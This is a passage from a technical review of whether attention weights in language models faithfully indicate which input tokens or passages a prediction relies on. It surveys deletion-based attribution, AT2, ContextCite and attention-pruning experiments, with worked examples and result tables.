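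The win rate also depends on how the test removes the other words, so a degree of faithfulness is more convincing when different tests agree on it. For Llama-3.2 on sentence pairs, attention had a win rate of 86.4% when Basu and Chakraborty deleted the other words, but 42.6% when they replaced them with words from other texts. For Qwen on the same pairs, the two methods gave 77.3% and 77.5%. Across all 28 combinations of model and task, changing the method moved attention's win rate across their 55% threshold for positive evidence in 5.

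### Attention or input attribution

Bastings and Filippova observe that most researchers who use attention as an explanation want to know which input words mattered most for a prediction. The explanation is usually meant for a model developer, who needs it to be faithful because the model may not reason as people do.

Input attribution methods, also called saliency methods, exist for this purpose. They include multiplying gradients by inputs and deleting words one at a time. Most of them account for the whole computation from input words to output, whereas an attention weight describes only one step. Bastings and Filippova find it ironic that researchers check attention against gradients when they could use the gradients themselves. They see no argument in favour of attention for this goal and this user.

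They accept that attention could be useful for other purposes. Studying what attention heads do is a legitimate goal, and in one experiment, attention trained on human examples helped people finish a task faster. They also concede that attribution methods are limited, since a list of word scores can hardly explain a complex model fully.

Bibal and colleagues reply that it would be convenient if attention weights explained a model, since the model learns them anyway, and that the debate has prompted work on making attention more faithful. Neither point is a reason for a developer to prefer attention today.

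Others question whether attribution methods are any better. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (Chaszczewicz, 2023) describes an experiment in which Adebayo and colleagues compared saliency maps from properly trained image classifiers with maps from classifiers that had random parameters or had learned from random labels. Only two methods fully passed, and many of the others produced similar-looking maps in all cases. In Basu and Chakraborty's tests on short film reviews, attention had a higher win rate than gradients in all seven models when they deleted the other words. But its win rate was only 45% to 53% in three of those models, so beating gradients did not make it a good guide.

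A better reply accepts Bastings and Filippova's goal and uses attention to reach it more cheaply. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, define a passage's influence as the effect of removing it, which is also how context reliance works. Their method, AT2, proceeds in three steps:

1. For a set of example texts, remove random parts of the input and record how much the probability of the model's original answer changes.
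2. Learn one coefficient for each attention head, so that the weighted sum of the heads' attention predicts these changes as well as possible.
3. For a new text, calculate each passage's score from the attention weights and the learned coefficients, without removing anything.

The score for passage $s$ is

$$\text{score}(s) = \sum_{\ell, h} \theta_{\ell h}\, a_{\ell h}(s)$$

where $a_{\ell h}(s)$ is the attention that head *h* in layer $\ell$ gives to the passage, averaged over the words of the answer, and $\theta_{\ell h}$ is that head's coefficient. Suppose one head gives two passages 0.8 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.1 and 0.8. A simple average gives both passages 0.45. If removing text shows that only the first head predicts influence, the coefficients might be 1 and 0, and the scores become 0.8 and 0.1.

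Cohen-Wang and colleagues show how heads differ using a question about the shortest field goal in an American football game. One head in the model Phi-3.5-mini attended strongly to the three distances mentioned in its answer, while two others attended to seemingly unrelated parts of the report. AT2 performed about as well as methods that remove text many times for every new example, and was several times more efficient. It worked even where averaging attention over all heads was quite inaccurate. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) applies a similar idea to models that reason about images, using each head's average attention to an image region to predict the effect of blocking attention to that region.

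Bastings and Filippova's claim that gradients take little computation also holds less well for large language models, where calculating them takes considerable extra computation and memory. Still, AT2 supports much of their case. It uses attention weights, but its accuracy comes from measuring the effect of removing text, and it is itself an input attribution method. It shows that attention weights contain information about influence that a simple average can lose. Average attention entropy can lose this information too, because it treats all heads alike.

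### What people make of attention maps

In *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks*, Vashishth, Upadhyay and colleagues (2019) tested how plausible attention is by showing people the three words with the highest attention weights and asking whether those words were relevant to the model's prediction. They used film reviews and questions about short artificial stories. For each task, half of the 200 examples had the model's own weights and half had randomly shuffled ones.

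| | Film reviews, own weights | Film reviews, shuffled | Stories, own weights | Stories, shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top words judged relevant | 84% | 12% | 98.5% | 22% |
| Prediction correct | 91% | 84% | 98% | 24% |

The judges agreed closely with one another and found the model's own attention sensible on both tasks. On film reviews, though, the classifier was nearly as accurate when its attention made no sense, so the judges' approval was little evidence that it needed the weights they found sensible.

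Vashishth and colleagues think this is because attention over a single text works like a gate on each hidden state. They conclude that such weights do not reflect the model's reasoning. But a gate can be informative, since closing it on a word's state removes that state from the result. The small effect of shuffling the weights is stronger evidence for their conclusion.

In the story task, the question reaches the output layer only through the attention weights, so shuffling them destroys the link between question and answer. The same is true of the basic model for sentence pairs, where replacing learned weights with uniform ones in training and testing cut accuracy from 75.7% to 33.9%, about the same as guessing among three answers. The weights are clearly necessary in these models, but that doesn't establish whether they rank the words correctly.

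Other studies compare models' attention with the words people highlight or look at. Bibal and colleagues report that Sen and colleagues asked people to highlight important words and found that attention in bidirectional recurrent networks matched their choices fairly well. Sood and colleagues compared attention with eye movements during question answering and found a closer match on easier tasks. A poorer match went with lower accuracy in recurrent and convolutional networks, but not in XLNet, a transformer. *Does Attention Mechanism Possess the Feature of Human Reading?* (2022) found that a sentiment classifier and human readers focused on about 50% of the same words in one eye-tracking dataset and 40% in another, counting four words per sentence. Random attention matched the human readers less well.

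A model may attend to the same words as a human reader without using them in the same way. Basu and Chakraborty tested this on sentence pairs in which people had marked the important words. They measured how much each explanation overlapped with the human choices and correlated that overlap with the explanation's win rate. The correlation was between −0.04 and 0.04 in all three models. With about 400 texts per model, they could not rule out a weak relationship, but a good match with human choices was not a useful sign of faithfulness.

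### Better located but not more faithful

In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) found the same separation in medical images. They trained a network to distinguish three types of brain tumour in 3,064 scans from 233 patients, and used Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method, to produce heatmaps of the areas that supported each diagnosis.

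They then trained a second version with an extra objective that rewarded the network if flipping or cropping a scan changed the heatmap in the same way. They used radiologists' tumour outlines only to check the heatmaps, not to train either version.

| Measure | Ordinary training | With the extra objective |
|---|---|---|
| Brightest point of the heatmap lies in the tumour | 27.2% | 36.0% |
| Share of the heatmap that lies in the tumour | 11.2% | 18.0% |
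| Insertion score (higher is better) | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| Deletion score (lower is better) | 0.36 | 0.41 |
| Region removal score (higher is better) | 0.57 | 0.57 |

The scores in the last three rows measure faithfulness. The insertion score tracks the network's confidence as the test restores pixels to a blanked-out scan, starting with the most highlighted. The deletion score tracks confidence as the test removes pixels in the same order, so confidence should drop quickly if the heatmap is faithful. The third score is similar but uses whole regions.

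The new heatmaps were better located, but one faithfulness score improved, one got worse and one stayed the same, and the differences were smaller than the variation between groups of patients. A radiologist would probably still have preferred the new heatmaps. Earlier work had shown that the tumour type in these scans is predictable from areas outside the tumour. If the network uses those areas, a heatmap that concentrates on the tumour looks more reassuring but describes the network less accurately. The experiment used one dataset and one type of network, and it did not involve attention weights, but the difference between looking reassuring and describing the network accurately matters for any heatmap.

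### How the debate has settled

Bibal and colleagues sort the work that followed the first two papers by the kind of contribution it makes:

- further evidence that attention is not an explanation;
- analyses of why it fails;
- results that differ by task;
- criticism of the evaluation methods;
- studies with people;
- attempts to make attention a better explanation.

Researchers sometimes seem to disagree because they are asking different questions. For example, Clark and colleagues found heads in BERT that attend from verbs to their direct objects. This explains what a head does in general, whereas Jain and Wallace asked why a model made one particular prediction, so both findings can be true. Bibal and colleagues also complain that most researchers test only one or two tasks, on different models, and often do not cite related work from other fields.

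One remedy they favour is supervised attention, which trains a model to attend to words that people have marked. Several studies found that this also improved accuracy. Supervision makes attention more plausible almost by definition, but Akter and colleagues' results are a reason to test faithfulness separately.

In their joint talk in December 2023, Jain and Wiegreffe agreed that researchers must evaluate plausibility and faithfulness separately. They said faithfulness is hard to evaluate because there is no ground truth, so researchers have to persuade others that their tests are meaningful. They also warned against drawing analogies with human attention too quickly, since attention maps are easy to compute and satisfying to look at.

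Jain and Wiegreffe calculated that a LLaMA model with 40 layers and 40 heads per layer produces about 160,000 attention patterns for a text of 100 tokens. They concluded that attention was "no longer very useful" for explaining individual predictions, partly because researchers now care about different tasks. A heatmap suits a film review, where particular words reveal the answer, better than an exam question, where much of the answer may come from knowledge the model acquired in training. They still considered attention important for understanding how transformers work in general.

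Clearer definitions have not become standard practice. Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, used a language model to classify 617 explainability papers from three leading machine learning conferences. Only 11% formally defined what an explanation should achieve, although 56% claimed to evaluate faithfulness. In a separate survey of 34 researchers and practitioners, 23.5% said they had either not evaluated faithfulness or assumed it. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem.

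### Attention spread and causes

The statement "this head spreads 90% of its attention over 40 tokens" describes one part of a model. It is transparent in the weakest sense, and anyone can check it by adding up the weights. "The model relies on 40 tokens" is a causal claim, since it implies that the output would change if those tokens were different. In *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, Jacovi and Goldberg later redefined faithfulness as the accurate attribution of causality to the model. A claim about context reliance therefore needs evidence of faithfulness. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* similarly argues that observing attention weights without intervening cannot establish a cause.

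Like heatmaps, measures of spread can be plausible without being faithful. People can easily take low entropy for focus and high entropy for careful use of the whole text, because they read in both of these ways themselves. Bibal and colleagues report that when Meister and colleagues trained models to attend more narrowly, attention generally agreed less with other measures of word importance. Agreement between such measures is an imperfect test, but the result doesn't support treating narrower attention as a more reliable explanation, even though it is easier to interpret.

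If faithfulness is a matter of degree, attention spread can still have a limited use. A researcher could take several hundred texts and measure both the spread and the effect of removing context. Spread might predict that effect in summarisation, where a model combines many passages, but not in looking up a phone number, where one passage is enough. It would then be a reasonable substitute for removing context when that model summarises similar texts, but not for other models or tasks until someone had repeated the comparison.

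## Deleting context and checking whether attention predicts the effect

To find out whether attention indicates context reliance, researchers can compare it with the log-probability that an output loses when they remove some of the context. Suppose a model has read a report on a company and gives "1987" a probability of 0.8 when asked when the company was founded. Without the report, the probability is 0.1. The drop in log-probability is

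$$\ln 0.8 - \ln 0.1 = \ln 8 \approx 2.08 \text{ nats}$$

When an answer's probability falls from 0.8 to 0.1, its log-probability drops by about 2.08 nats (the unit for natural logarithms), or 3 bits in base 2. The log-probability of a longer answer is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so the drops add up too. A fall from 0.008 to 0.001 counts as the same drop, although the model was never likely to give an answer with a probability that low.

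### Shortening the context

Cífka and Liutkus (2022), in *Black-box language model explanation by context length probing*, shortened the context instead of cutting pieces out of it. Their method predicts the same next token from only the last token, then from the last two, and so on up to 1,023. It compares each prediction $P_c$, made with *c* tokens of context, with the prediction $P_{\max}$ from the longest context:

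$$D_c = \sum_w P_{\max}(w) \ln \frac{P_{\max}(w)}{P_c(w)}$$

The sum covers every token *w* in the vocabulary. In the company example, if all other answers count as a single alternative, the probabilities are 0.8 and 0.2 with the report and 0.1 and 0.9 without it, so $D_c$ is 1.36.

A token's importance is how much $D_c$ falls when the context grows just enough to include it. In one passage, an owl swoops into a dining room, and some lines later a guest is "mortally afraid of birds". The most important tokens for predicting "birds" included "owl" and "swoop". The score measures only what a token adds to the text after it, so if a fact appears twice, the later mention gets most of the credit and the earlier one may get none.

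Cífka and Liutkus applied the method to two GPT-2 models and the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, using eight English documents. For most types of word, GPT-J's error levelled off after 16 to 64 tokens of context. Proper nouns were the hardest to predict from short contexts, but their error kept falling, and from 162 tokens onwards they were easier to predict than common nouns.

These early results come from models that are small by current standards, and later work has extended them to newer designs. In *How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?*, Sun and Hsieh (2024) shuffled the distant context instead of deleting it, which keeps the words but destroys their order, and measured how much this changed the vectors of later tokens. In models of about 0.5 billion parameters, recurrent networks relied mostly on nearby text, while hybrids of recurrence and attention also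 encoded distant text. A standard transformer tested on texts longer than its training texts was affected about equally by every part of the context. Sun and Hsieh interpret this as the model absorbing noise, so strong reliance on context is not always useful.

Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Entropy of Context Length Scaling in LLMs*, found that well-trained models predict ordinary text better as the visible context grows, though the gains shrink. But on three tasks from a long-context benchmark, most of the Qwen3 models they tested did best with an intermediate amount of context. Beyond that amount, extra text made the output worse, and a measure of reliance like $D_c$ counts such a change the same way as an improvement.

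### Subtracting a token's contribution

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, measure each context token's importance without running the model again. They split the model's final scores for the next word into one part per context token, plus a remainder that belongs to no token. A token's importance is how much the log-probability of the next word falls when they subtract that token's part and apply the softmax again.

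Suppose a model scores "groom" at 3 and all other words together at 1, which gives "groom" a probability of 0.88. If "wedding" contributed 2 to the score for "groom" and nothing to the other score, subtracting that contribution leaves both scores at 1. The probability of "groom" falls to 0.50, a drop of 0.82 bits in log probability.

They compared this measure with attention weights in an OPT model with 125 million parameters, using about 163 million pairs of context token and predicted token from one collection of texts and 26 million from another. The measure correlated weakly with attention averaged over the heads of each layer. The correlation was strongest in the first layer, where attention applies to vectors that have not yet mixed. Gradients correlated somewhat better with the measure. The context words with the largest effects were mainly those that often occur with the predicted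 word, as "wedding" does with "groom".

The result is evidence against using layer averages as a measure of importance, but a few heads could track importance closely even if the average over all heads does not. The subtraction also keeps the attention weights and other internal settings from the original run, whereas a real deletion would change them.

### What to put in the gap

A deletion can change the output just by making the text strange, as Bastings and Filippova noted. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) lists alternatives to deletion, including a neutral placeholder and words sampled from other texts. A placeholder may be just as unfamiliar to the model as a gap.

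The way tokens are changed affects which methods look best. *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods* (2024) tested how well different methods find important tokens by changing the tokens they picked out in four ways: having a language model rewrite them, inserting a meaningless token, erasing them, and blocking attention to them. The ranking of the methods was consistent when different language models did the rewriting, but it differed considerably under the other kinds of change. The rewritten texts also stayed in distribution for the tested model.

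Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, avoid choosing a replacement by averaging over all of them. For a prompt *p* and a response *r*, the score of the token at one position is

$$A = \ln \frac{P(r \mid p)}{\sum_v P(v \mid \text{rest of } p)\; P(r \mid p \text{ with } v \text{ in that position})}$$

Each possible token *v* is weighted by its probability in that position. Suppose the original token has a probability of 0.6 there and gives the response a probability of 0.8, while the only alternative has a probability of 0.4 and gives the response a probability of 0.1. The average is 0.52 and the score is 0.43. If the rest of the prompt had made the original token certain, the score would be zero, even if a different token would have made the response much less likely.

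### How many runs deletion takes

*ContextCite* (2024) needs fewer runs than deleting tokens one at a time, because it deletes random sets of sentences. It records the probability of the original answer after each deletion and fits a linear model with one coefficient per sentence, which serves as that sentence's importance score. The fitting procedure pushes most coefficients to zero, since an answer usually depends on few sentences, and in one example 32 runs were enough for 98 sentences. *AttriBoT* (2024) speeds up deletion in other ways, such as running a smaller model in place of the one under study, but smaller substitutes give less accurate scores.

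Neither method guarantees its accuracy. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, prove that the effects of deleting every token, one at a time, can be estimated to within an error proportional to ε from a number of runs proportional to $\sqrt{\ln(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$. Halving the error slightly more than doubles the number of runs, but a longer prompt adds none. They also prove that no method can do better in their setting. Each run takes more computation than an ordinary one, and the guarantee holds only if the model responds smoothly when tokens are partly suppressed. In their experiments, the behaviour of Llama-3.2-1B, a small model, was consistent with this assumption.

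### Evidence in more than one place

More runs do not help if the model can find the same fact elsewhere, and documents often state a fact more than once. *One Fact, Many Places* (Yuan, Yao and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a survey figure of 92% that appears in two charts and two passages of text. Yuan and colleagues tested four models on questions about such facts, with at least one copy always in the input. They covered up the copy that the benchmark lists as the source, and then every copy they had found.

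| Model | Questions answered correctly at first | Still correct with the listed copy covered | Still correct with all copies covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 29 | 86.2% | 31.0% |
| InternVL3-8B | 26 | 76.9% | 30.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 32 | 93.8% | 53.1% |
| Qwen3-4B (text only) | 25 | 76.0% | 20.0% |

Between 41% and 56% of the correct answers stayed correct when one copy was covered but not when every copy was. Deleting one passage at a time would suggest that these answers did not depend on the document. The samples are small, and some answers stayed correct in both tests because the figure was still visible in a chart or logo. Even covering every copy does not show which one the model used.

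Removing random sets of passages gives a different result from removing one at a time. Suppose an answer has probability 0.8 if at least one of two copies of a fact is present and 0.1 if neither is. Deleting either copy alone has no effect, so both score zero. If each copy is instead absent half the time, the average probability is 0.8 when the first copy is present and 0.45 when it is absent. Each copy then scores 0.35, and together they account for the full drop of 0.7. Yuan and colleagues found this kind of split with ContextCite. The listed copy scored about a third as much as a fact that appeared only once, but all the copies together scored about the same as such a fact.

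*Context Dependence and Reliability in Autoregressive Language Models* (2026) reports that when context is repeated, attention-based scores can look stable because they spread importance over the copies, but they don't show which context the model needs.

The model may also have the deleted information in its memory. *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026) replaced a date or number in retrieved passages with a false one and asked the question again, to see whether the model would use the false value or give the original from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the original value without any passages for 220 claims, so deleting the passages would suggest that it did not need them. But when the passages contained a false value, the model gave that value in 191 of the 220 cases. Deleting context and altering it can therefore lead to opposite conclusions about whether a model relies on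 it.

Abbas and colleagues also tested whether deletion could tell answers from memory apart from answers based on the passages. Given one answer of each kind, the scores from deleting one passage at a time ranked the two correctly 54% to 67% of the time across six models, where chance is 50%. ContextCite did no better than chance on the one model they tried. They think this is because deletion removes support for every possible answer, whereas putting a false value in the passages makes the model choose between the passages and memory. Their own test, which uses false values, only covers claims with a number to change, and its results depend on how far the number is changed. Qwen2.5-7B answered from memory in 4.6% of cases when the false date was a few years off and 16.3% when it was more than a century off.

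*How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (Trinh, Zhu and Szyller, 2026) compares models before and after training them on the relevant facts. Four methods based largely on removing context ranked the passages quite differently in the two versions. For Llama 3 8B, the agreement between the two rankings was 0.36 to 0.43, where 1 means identical. Trinh and colleagues call this unfaithful, because a passage supports an answer whether or not the model already knows the fact. For measuring reliance, though, a lower score after training may be correct, since the trained model needs the passage less.

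### How AT2 learns which heads to use

AT2, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, uses attention to predict the effects of deletion, with one learned coefficient per head. They learned the coefficients from 2,000 example texts with the model's own answers, making 32 random deletions in each. Every deletion hid about half of the tokens by blocking attention to them in every layer and head. All heads start with the same coefficient, so a token's initial score is its plain averaged attention. Training then adjusts the coefficients so that the summed scores of the tokens still visible after each deletion correlate as closely as possible with the probability of the original answer. This probability is put on a scale that stretches out values near 0 and 1.

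Blocking attention everywhere edits the attention weights, but it works as deletion here because no later position can read the hidden tokens. Training AT2 takes about 64,000 runs of the model, as many as a method that needs 32 deletions per text would use on 2,000 texts. AT2 therefore saves computation only when there are more than 2,000 texts.

Cohen-Wang and colleagues use two measures to judge such methods. The top-*k* drop is the fall in the log-probability of the answer when the *k* highest-scoring passages are removed. The linear datamodeling score is a rank correlation computed over many random deletions. It compares the sum of the remaining passages' scores with the actual probability of the answer after each deletion.

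Suppose a method gives passages A, B and C scores of 0.8, 0.3 and 0.1, and the answer has a probability of 0.8 when all three are in the context.

| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Actual probability of the answer |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 1.1 | 0.75 |
| A and C | 0.9 | 0.78 |
| B and C | 0.4 | 0.10 |
| C | 0.1 | 0.05 |

Removing the top passage, A, lowers the probability from 0.8 to 0.10, so the top-1 drop is 2.08 nats. Ranking by the sums swaps the first two rows but orders the others correctly, so the rank correlation is 0.8. A method can do well on one score and badly on the other, for instance if it finds the most important passage but orders the rest at random.

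### What AT2 found

Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested AT2 on summaries and question answering with Llama-3.1-8B and Phi-3.5-mini. They also tested it on DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, a model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, to find which parts of the reasoning influenced the answer. They used 400 examples from each dataset and compared AT2 with averaged attention, gradients, and a deletion method similar to ContextCite that used 32 to 256 deletions per text.

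AT2 beat averaged attention and gradients on all three models. Averaged attention did especially poorly on Phi-3.5-mini, but AT2 still performed nearly as well as the deletion method did with many deletions.

After training, AT2 took less than half the time of one ordinary run of Llama-3.1-8B. It did about as well when the researchers trained it on general instructions instead of examples from the task, so the useful heads were much the same across these tasks. In Phi-3.5-mini, the heads with large coefficients were mostly in the middle layers, while in the other two models they were spread more evenly.

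The researchers also used the scores to prune context for HotpotQA, a set of questions whose answers combine facts from two passages among several distractors. They kept the highest-scoring passages, deleted the others and asked the model to answer again. On 4,000 questions, pruning with AT2 improved the answers more than pruning with averaged attention or with the deletion method at 32 deletions. Each low-scoring passage should have little influence on the answer by itself, so the gain may come from removing many small distractions at once.

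Pruning is a useful check because the other two tests, the top-*k* drop and the rank correlation, are partly circular. AT2 learns from deletions, and both tests measure the effects of deletions. Trinh and colleagues point out that these tests therefore cannot expose errors that deletion itself makes. If a model can produce a fact without the context, AT2 learns to give the passage stating it a low score, which improves AT2's results on both tests. Adding up scores also cannot represent a context that contains two copies of a fact when either one is enough.

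### Whether the learned heads carry over

Later work is less positive about how well the coefficients transfer. *AttnTrace* (2025) tested methods on finding malicious text planted in a long context to control the model's answer. AT2 did worse than the paper's own method, which runs attention on random subsets of the context and is slower. The paper suggests that the heads AT2 learns may not suit a different task, and that attention becomes too dispersed when it falls on many tokens at once. This dispersion makes the influential text harder to find, although that text may still control the output. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model*, which extends the approach to images, trains only on cases where the model answered correctly, so its coefficients may be less reliable for explaining mistakes.

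It may also be possible to choose heads without deletions. *RCStat* (2025) ranks them by its own statistic, without examples labelled with the correct source. On one dataset, using only the top-ranked heads to find the right passage was 3% more accurate than using all of them, while using the bottom-ranked heads lowered accuracy by 61%. This test measures whether a method finds the passage that supports an answer, but not whether the answer would change without it. The paper also reports that the final attention weights could not distinguish the useful heads from the others.

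Attention weights can therefore help predict counterfactual influence, but finding out which heads to trust requires deleting or altering context in that model. AT2 uses how much attention these heads give each passage, not how widely they spread it, so its success does not show that attention entropy or any other measure of spread predicts context reliance.

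## Changing attention inside the model

AT2 uses deletions to learn which heads' weights to trust. Researchers can also test whether a model needs its attention weights by changing them and leaving the text as it is. Jain and Wallace did this by shuffling a classifier's attention weights. Other researchers have removed the highest weights, removed all but the highest, fixed the weights in advance, raised them for chosen words, or blocked attention between two parts of a prompt.

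### Removing the highest weights

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, used an easier test of attention than Jain and Wallace did. They checked whether the weights correctly rank the importance of the hidden states that enter the attention layer, regardless of which words those states came from. Their classifiers predicted a review's rating or the topic of a Yahoo Answers question. Some applied attention to all the words at once, while others applied it first to the words of each sentence and then to the sentences.

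Serrano and Smith ran the model normally, then set one or more weights in the last attention layer to zero, rescaled the rest to sum to 1 and recomputed the prediction. Without rescaling, the weighted sum would shrink towards zero in a way that never happened in training.

In the recurrent models that attend to sentences, removing the sentence with the highest attention weight changed the predicted class in only about 9% to 14% of texts, depending on the dataset. In 8.7% of Yahoo Answers texts, removing that sentence changed the prediction but removing a random one did not. The reverse happened in 1.3%. The top sentence therefore mattered more than a random one, but usually neither removal changed the class. Serrano and Smith think this is probably because several sentences can each reveal the topic on their own.

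They then kept removing weights, from the highest down, until the class changed. A good ranking should need few removals. Suppose that a classifier predicts "positive" when the weighted sum of four states' scores is above zero:

| State | Weight | Score | Weight × score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| B | 0.3 | −1 | −0.3 |
| C | 0.2 | 3 | 0.6 |
| D | 0.1 | −2 | −0.2 |

The sum is 0.5, so the prediction is positive. If the states are removed in order of weight, the sum becomes negative only after the third removal, because removing B makes the positive prediction stronger. Removing C alone is enough. Rescaling changes the size of the sum but not its sign. Attention weights cannot show which states count against a prediction, but the gradient of the predicted class's probability with respect to each weight can, and ranking the states by gradient puts C first.

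Serrano and Smith compared the two rankings in 16 models whose hidden states already contained information from other words or sentences. In ten of them, the gradient ranking changed the predicted class with fewer removals than the attention ranking on more than half of the texts. In all 16, the texts where the gradient ranking needed fewer removals outnumbered those where the attention ranking did by a factor of at least 1.6. But the attention ranking often needed fewer removals than a random order. The test suits gradients because it measures how well a method identifies the states that support the predicted class.

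The number of words that must be removed to change the class is more relevant to attention spread. In recurrent models that attend to all the words, often hundreds of them, the class frequently stayed the same until a large share of the words had been removed. The softmax usually gives a few words high weights and the rest tiny ones, so a measure of spread would make such a classifier appear to depend on a few words, even though its decision often stayed the same after those words were removed.

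Much of this is due to the encoder. In models that process each word separately before attention, the predicted class changed after far fewer removals, and attention ranked the words about as well as gradients did. In a recurrent network, such as Jain and Wallace's BiLSTM, the hidden states share information, so removing some of them probably leaves their information available in others.

Serrano and Smith warn that their test would not suit language models, because with thousands of possible next tokens, almost any change could alter the most likely one.

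### Replacing learned attention with constant weights

Hassid, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *How Much Does Attention Actually Attend?*, tested whether transformers need attention weights that vary with the text. They replaced each head's weights with their average over many texts, so that position 5, for example, always gives the same weight to position 3. Words can still influence each other because the value vectors still depend on the text, but the words no longer affect the attention weights.

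They tested two sizes each of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa, which read a whole text at once. They kept the models' parameters fixed and trained a small classifier on top for each of six English tasks. Using constant attention weights in every head lowered scores by an average of 8% relative to the original scores. Using them only in the half of the heads that seemed to depend least on varying weights usually caused no major loss.

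The smaller RoBERTa illustrates how much the tasks differ. The scores are on different scales, but 1 is the maximum for all of them.

| Task | Learned attention | Constant attention | All attention weights set to zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judging whether a sentence is grammatical | 0.47 | 0.31 | 0.09 |
| Deciding whether two sentences are paraphrases | 0.85 | 0.82 | 0.80 |
| Judging sentiment | 0.91 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
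| Deciding whether one sentence follows from another | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Finding names | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.57 |
| Labelling parts of speech | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.87 |

Finding names depends heavily on context, since the score falls to 0.57 when words cannot exchange information, but it hardly depends on attention weights that vary with the text. Relying on context is therefore different from relying on particular attention weights. Constant attention patterns may be enough for this task because the useful words are often nearby. In about 90% of these patterns, tokens attended mostly to themselves or their neighbours. The score for judging grammar fell by a third with constant patterns, perhaps because the words that must agree can be any distance apart.

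Better models lost more performance from the change, so stronger models may make more use of varying attention. The change also reduced performance more on predicting missing words, which these models were trained to do, than on the six tasks. Hassid and colleagues think this is because the models are specialised for predicting missing words, since ELECTRA, which was trained on a different task, lost less. But ELECTRA was much worse at predicting missing words before the change, so it had less performance to lose.

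The 8% figure does not apply to models that generate text. It comes from older models, and the trained classifier may have compensated for some of the lost performance. Hassid and colleagues note that a better choice of constant weights could reduce the drop further.

### Keeping only the highest weights

Pankov and Harik's 90% rule counts the tokens that hold most of the attention weight. In *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition*, Mudarisov and colleagues count the tokens a head must keep for the model to predict text nearly as well as before. For a chosen number *N*, the method works as follows:

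1. At every position in every head and layer, rank the available tokens by attention weight.
2. Keep the *N* highest weights unchanged and set the others to zero.
3. Continue the run with the altered outputs, so that later layers rank tokens using weights computed from these outputs.
4. Measure the loss, which is the average negative log-probability of the actual next tokens, and compare it with the unaltered model's loss.

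If $\mathcal{L}$ is the original loss, $\mathcal{L}_N$ the loss with *N* tokens per head, and τ the tolerance, the effective attention set size is

$$N^*_\tau = \min\left\{N : \frac{\mathcal{L}_N - \mathcal{L}}{\mathcal{L}} \le \tau\right\}$$

For example, if the original loss is 2.00 and the tolerance is 5%, the altered model's loss may be at most 2.10. The published sizes are estimates because the search tests only some values of *N* and the loss does not always fall smoothly as *N* rises.

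The table gives the estimates for nine models on texts of 1,024 tokens, with 50 texts from each source.

| Model | Web pages, 1% tolerance | Web pages, 5% | Web pages, 10% | Wikipedia, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 99 | 39 | 24 | 42 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 61 | 33 | 21 | 31 |
| Gemma-7B | 283 | 226 | 206 | 195 |
| Gemma-2-9B | not tested | 12 | 7 | 12 |
| Llama-2-7B | 191 | 85 | 59 | 101 |
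| Llama-3.2-1B | 61 | 18 | 10 | 19 |
| Llama-3-8B | 60 | 16 | 10 | 20 |
| Mistral-7B | 51 | 14 | 10 | 16 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 105 | 32 | 16 | 40 |

Seven of the nine models stayed within 5% of their original loss when each head kept 12 to 42 tokens. Keeping the same number of random tokens increased the loss much more, so attention weights help identify the tokens that matter for prediction. Ranking tokens by the length of their contribution instead gave almost the same token counts, except in Llama-2-7B, where it reduced the estimated number needed to stay within 5% on web pages from 85 to 60.

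These numbers do not measure how many tokens of the text a model uses, because each head can keep different tokens. Mistral-7B has 1,024 heads, and if each keeps 14 tokens at a position, together they make 14,336 selections, enough to include every token of the text many times.

The estimate also doesn't describe a typical head, because the same limit applies throughout the model and a few sensitive heads can raise the estimate. Limiting only Gemma-7B's first layer to 128 tokens raised the loss by 70.9%, and limiting a single head in that layer raised it by 62.1% on a smaller sample. In Qwen-2.5-7B, limiting any one layer to 16 tokens raised the loss by at most 1.86%. Gemma-7B's estimate of 226 probably reflects a small part of the model.

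Mudarisov and colleagues also tried to predict the required size without running the whole search. A statistic combining the discarded contributions with the gradient of the loss predicted it to within a factor of about 1.7 on average, compared with about 3.4 for a rule based on *N* alone. They tested this on only four models.

### Why longer texts need more tokens

Mudarisov and colleagues gave three models between 256 and 2,048 tokens of the same texts and measured the loss on the same final 128 tokens each time. The table gives the estimates for web pages at the 5% tolerance, with the share of the context in brackets.

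| Context length | Qwen-2.5-7B | Gemma-7B | Llama-3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 16 (6.3%) | 76 (29.7%) | 10 (3.9%) |
| 512 | 31 (6.1%) | 150 (29.3%) | 17 (3.3%) |
| 1,024 | 43 (4.2%) | 280 (27.3%) | 32 (3.1%) |
| 2,048 | 78 (3.8%) | 504 (24.6%) | 57 (2.8%) |

At 1,024 tokens, these estimates are higher than those for the nine models because the earlier test scored every position. Positions near the start of a text have few tokens to attend to, so they lose little or nothing when *N* is small.

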